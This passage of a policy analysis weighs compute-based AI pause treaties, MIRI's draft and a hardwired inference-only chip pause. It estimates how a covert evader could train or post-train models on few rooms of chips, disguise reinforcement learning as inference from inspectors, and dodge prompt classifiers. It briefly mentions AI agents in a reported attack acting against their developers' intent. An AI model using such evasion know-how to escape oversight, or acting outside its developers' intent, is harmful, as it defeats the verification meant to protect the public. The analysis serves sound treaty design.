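At 50 per cent a year, the limit still works fairly well after five years, when a run of 10^24 FLOP would be equivalent to only about twice DeepSeek-V3's training compute. At threefold a year, the same run would be equivalent to about half the compute that Fithian's figures imply for GPT-6 Astra. The bottom row assumes that a very fast rate lasts for five years, which is doubtful even without a treaty.

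The registration threshold weakens at the same rate, as Scher and colleagues point out. If methods improve threefold each year, the threshold of 16 H100s would have to fall to fewer than two after two years, and to about a fifteenth of one after five, which MIRI estimates is slower than most consumer hardware. The memory threshold would fall more gradually, from 1,280 GB to about 430 GB after two years and 82 GB after five (roughly the memory of a single H100), because the best model size grows only with the square root of compute.

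Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another jump like that could give the parties very little warning that they need to adjust their limits.

### What Anthropic's figures imply

Anthropic said on 4 December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. That total includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. A ban starting at 10^27 FLOP, as in two of the proposals described earlier, would have permitted all of those models. IT之家 reports that McCandlish said relying on a threshold of 10^26 had also left unregulated the Hugging Face attack, in which AI agents acted in ways their developers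 had not intended.

backslashN considers the statement very bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. One proposal, called Plan A, would even have made new algorithms public, on the assumption that the authorities were already monitoring every group of chips large enough to exploit them. Another forum member, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the important number is the compute needed for dangerous abilities, and that Anthropic's strongest models may be among the exceptions to "most". Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods developed since would cut this to 10^26.

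MIRI's limit is one hundredth of 10^26 FLOP. Starting from today's methods, a training run at the limit would match a current run of 10^26 FLOP after 11 years if efficiency improves at Rahman's rate, a little over four years if it triples each year, and two and a half years if it grows sixfold each year. It would take less time to match the Claude models that used much less than 10^26 FLOP.

An evader who ignores the limit gains even more, because the cost of a covert run rises steeply with its size. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP of well-planned training in one data centre today. No run in Rahman's results would reach it, since even the $3.8 billion run is equivalent to only 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP after both adjustments. The next table shows which of the simulated runs would be enough later.

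| Yearly gain | FLOP needed after 2 years | Covert run that reaches it | FLOP needed after 5 years | Covert run that reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 4.4 × 10^25 | None | 1.3 × 10^25 | Slightly over 625 rooms, $441 million |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 625 rooms, $441 million | 4.1 × 10^23 | 2 rooms, $1.6 million |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 7 rooms, $6.3 million | 1.3 × 10^22 | 1 room, under two weeks |

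These figures assume that the evader knows the new methods and that the methods work equally well on scattered chips. Leading companies keep many of their methods secret, so an outsider would probably lag behind them. Even so, the rate of algorithmic progress affects the evader's costs far more than the memory threshold does. The threshold adds perhaps 50 per cent to the price of a run, while two years of threefold gains make a previously unattainable capability achievable for $441 million.

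### Starting from an existing model

MIRI's draft treats any training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training and bans it above 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues say developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and they expect many of these to have public weights by the time an agreement starts. They think governments cannot stop people from using such models but can stop them from making large modifications.

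Published weights cannot be recalled because they are an ordinary computer file, small enough for a model of 70 billion parameters to fit on a portable drive. A government could order a website to delete the file, but people would keep the copies they had already downloaded. The LessWrong post *we need a hardware moratorium now* points out that the same is true of weights stolen from a company, and that whoever has the weights can use every known technique for removing a model's safety training.

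The longer governments delay a pause, the better the models that will already exist when it begins. Scher and colleagues want the pause to begin before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe just by being run. After that, a limit on training would be too late, and governments would also have to control inference, which requires much more intrusive checks.

Post-training can make an existing model much more capable. According to Kaplan's data, reported by IT之家, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same pre-training loss but score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. Kaplan also warned that limiting pre-training alone might push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning. The separate limit on post-training in MIRI's draft is a sensible response to that risk, but it is also the limit that an evader could break with the fewest chips.

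### Reinforcement learning over slow links

In reinforcement learning, generating attempts at tasks and updating the weights are separate jobs, so they can run in different rooms. The room where attempts are generated sends out text and scores and occasionally receives new weights.

This takes very little bandwidth. At the rate MIRI estimated for serving a model, 16 chips would send about 0.3 MB of text per second, or 2.6 Mbit/s. New weights for a model of 90 billion parameters take up 90 GB in 8-bit format. Sending them at 100 Mbit/s takes two hours, but the chips can keep generating text with the old weights until the new ones arrive. By contrast, two rooms pre-training a model of that size with full updates at every step would have to exchange 180 GB about every 17 seconds.

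INTELLECT-2 trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way on more than 800 nodes and used about four-fifths of its compute for generation. These figures are not enough to calculate its total FLOP, so the run is good evidence that the method works but much weaker evidence that it works at 10^23 FLOP.

With the same split, an evader could use four rooms for generation and a fifth for updates. If the fifth room held the whole model and its optimizer, the rooms would not exchange gradients, and the run would avoid the losses from averaging replicas. Inspectors looking for signs of training would find only inference in four of the five rooms, so they would have to examine what the model was generating and where the text went.

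The number of rooms needed to reach 10^23 FLOP depends on how efficiently the chips work. Chips that generate text often spend much of their time fetching weights from memory, so the last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that they achieve 10 per cent of their rated speed.

| Time available | 8-bit, 50% utilisation | 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 16-bit, 10% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
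| 2 years | 1 room | 1 room | 1 room |
| 6 months | 1 room | 1 room | 4 rooms |
| 1 month | 3 rooms | 6 rooms | 24 rooms |

A patient evader therefore needs only one room of 16 H100s, costing about $800,000. This is harder for inspectors than the two-room pre-training run, because a single room at the threshold needs no registration, while two full rooms that share a workload are an unregistered cluster from their first joint step. The single room's owner breaks the draft's rules only by passing 10^22 FLOP without approval, and the post-training ban only by passing 10^23 FLOP. Inspectors who found the room would have to prove how much training had been done, perhaps from logs or saved copies of the weights.

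One room's memory limits which models the evader can improve. Under the standard recipe, its 16 H100s can retrain all the weights of a model with up to 91 billion parameters. Larger published models may fit if the evader trains only a small part of them, because the unchanged weights need no gradients or optimizer averages. DeepSeek-R1's weights would take up 671 GB in 8-bit format, about half of the room's memory.

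The draft should also specify whether generation counts towards the limit. It defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes a model's parameters, including reinforcement learning. That probably includes generation, but a developer could argue that only the updates optimize the parameters. If that argument succeeded, a run with INTELLECT-2's split could use 5 × 10^23 FLOP in total and stay within the limit.

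### Banning the research

MIRI's main answer to algorithmic progress is to restrict research. The version of the treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It covers five kinds of work in Article VIII:

- improvements to the methods behind frontier models that would make them more capable, or make it more efficient to develop, deploy or use AI
- distributed or decentralised training, and training methods designed for consumer hardware
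- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Officials would class each activity as controlled or banned. Controlled research could continue if researchers let the authorities monitor and review it. Nobody could fund, teach, host or publish banned research, which would clearly include work such as DiLoCo, SparseLoCo and Covenant-72B.

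Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". Their main argument for it is that if methods kept improving threefold a year, authorities would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. They consider such monitoring morally undesirable, and it may be impossible. They also worry that research outside machine learning could succeed with far less compute, in which case controls on chips would achieve little.

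A ban cannot withdraw methods that researchers have already published. Rahman's simulator uses only published methods, so every training run it simulates would remain possible. The ban could prevent further improvements similar to the stronger compression that Covenant-72B demonstrated in 2026.

Enforcing the ban would be difficult because a small team can test a new method on few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* accepts that monitoring registered chips cannot stop people from developing better algorithms in a secret data centre and using them there. A secret team could also develop a method on hidden chips and use it for a larger run on monitored ones. MIRI's draft deals better with this route because it allows declared runs above 10^22 FLOP to use only methods on an approved list. If inspectors found an unfamiliar method in one of these runs, that would be evidence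 of banned research.

To uncover hidden research, MIRI would have governments interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, few enough for governments to interview many of them. This is reasonable for human researchers, but existing AI systems can also do research, and they would keep running under a pause on training. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that progress could speed up as AI takes over more work on algorithms, even if training runs barely grow. Rahman's 50 per cent therefore looks optimistic unless governments also restrict what existing models may work on.

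*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests using classifiers to check users' prompts and models' answers and tool use for restricted research. It acknowledges that inference takes relatively few chips, so this method would give high confidence only if the authorities monitored virtually every relevant cluster. A capable published model running at an unregistered site would escape the check. Lawful users would also have to accept software that reads everything they ask.

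The ban also raises a problem for scientific freedom, because it covers teaching and publishing as well as experiments. American courts have not settled whether the government may restrict speech in this way. US nuclear law treats some information as secret from the moment anyone creates it. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case as moot. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that the Supreme Court therefore never ruled on whether this secrecy rule violates freedom of speech.

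Scher and colleagues reply that states already restrict research on nuclear and chemical weapons, and say they hope to keep this ban narrow. But the wording of Article VIII is much broader. Read literally, it restricts any improvement in the efficiency of using AI, including a way to answer the same question with less electricity. Officials could move harmless work of this kind into the controlled class, but researchers would depend on those officials' judgement. The treaty would be better if it named the efficiency gains that matter for evasion, which are those in training.

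### Changing the limits in an emergency

If research continues despite the ban, the parties can lower the limits. The head of the agency MIRI proposes could lower them immediately, and could extend the list of restricted research, but any change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.

Thirty days is long enough to halt a declared training run but too short for a change in the registration threshold, because owners of newly covered chips would need time to register and move them. The draft gives the first owners 120 days. If later owners also had 120 days, an emergency change could lapse before most of them complied. Either the United States or China could also let the change lapse by withholding approval, for instance because its own companies owned many of the newly covered chips.

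The agency would also need to know how fast methods were improving. Scher and colleagues expect it to learn this partly by evaluating models from approved runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. But approved runs may use only listed methods, so the agency would learn little from them about what a secret team had discovered. The parties could instead agree in advance to lower the limits on a fixed schedule, with a vote needed to stop each reduction. The training limit would have to fall by about 9 per cent a month to offset threefold yearly gains.

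### The hardwired pause

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a different design, which they call a hardwired pause. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Holliday told Nautilus that these chips would restrict certain operations that training needs. The most extreme version, which the economist Barry Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday describe in Mint, builds the weights of one approved model into the chip. This chip cannot train the model because it cannot change the weights.

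The plan would keep AI services running for perhaps ten years while stopping developers from building new frontier models. Governments would phase out existing training-capable chips as production of inference-only chips grew. Some training-capable chips could remain in internationally governed "scientific preserves" for declared research.

Making new chips inference-only would remove most of the problem of covert distributed training for those chips. An evader could fill a thousand rooms with them and still have no practical way to pre-train a model. Inspectors would only need to identify the type of chip in a room, without working out what it had computed or which other rooms it was connected to. Governments would mainly have to watch factories, which are much harder to hide than small groups of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* considers covert factories for frontier AI chips infeasible today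 because production is too complex and the plants are too large.

Whether the plan also prevents covert reinforcement learning depends on the chip's design. If an inference-only chip could run any model, an evader could use it to generate attempts, which took four-fifths of the compute in INTELLECT-2, and would need old chips only for the updates. Holliday mentions that the chips could be restricted to approved models. This restriction seems close to essential against a covert evader, because it would prevent the chips from running the evader's modified weights.

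Existing chips are the main weakness. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday write in Mint that countries might not sustain a pause without a comprehensive enough census of these chips. A census faces the same difficulty as a registry, since roughly a million leading chips have no known owner and 16 are enough to violate the post-training ban in MIRI's draft.

Waiting for hidden chips to wear out would not work. Even if every hardware failure destroyed a chip, at Meta's rate of one per 50,000 chip-hours the share still working after ten years of continuous use would be

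e^(−87,600 ÷ 50,000) = 17 per cent

About 170,000 of a million untraced chips would survive, more than twice the number used in the largest run in Rahman's results. Most failures are repairable, so the real number would be higher.

Fithian answers that small violations matter less under this plan, which aims to stop anyone from moving well beyond models like GPT-6 Astra. In Mint, Fithian and two co-authors estimate that doing so would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, but they accept that it may be impossible to detect someone training a small model on a single computer. Focusing on such large runs makes the plan much easier to verify than MIRI's, but it also permits far more capable models from the start.

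Better algorithms would reduce that advantage. The best covert run in Rahman's results is equivalent to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, while the figure for Astra, estimated from its chips, is about 5 × 10^26. Methods about 24 times as efficient as today's would close the gap. If efficiency tripled every year, that would take less than three years; if it grew by 50 per cent a year, it would take nearly eight. The gap would last ten years only if gains stayed below about 37 per cent a year. A covert run that matched Astra would still need 75,000 old chips and an enormous amount of text, and going well beyond Astra would be harder. But Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday make the length of the pause depend on how fast training becomes more efficient, so their plan may also need some restriction on research.
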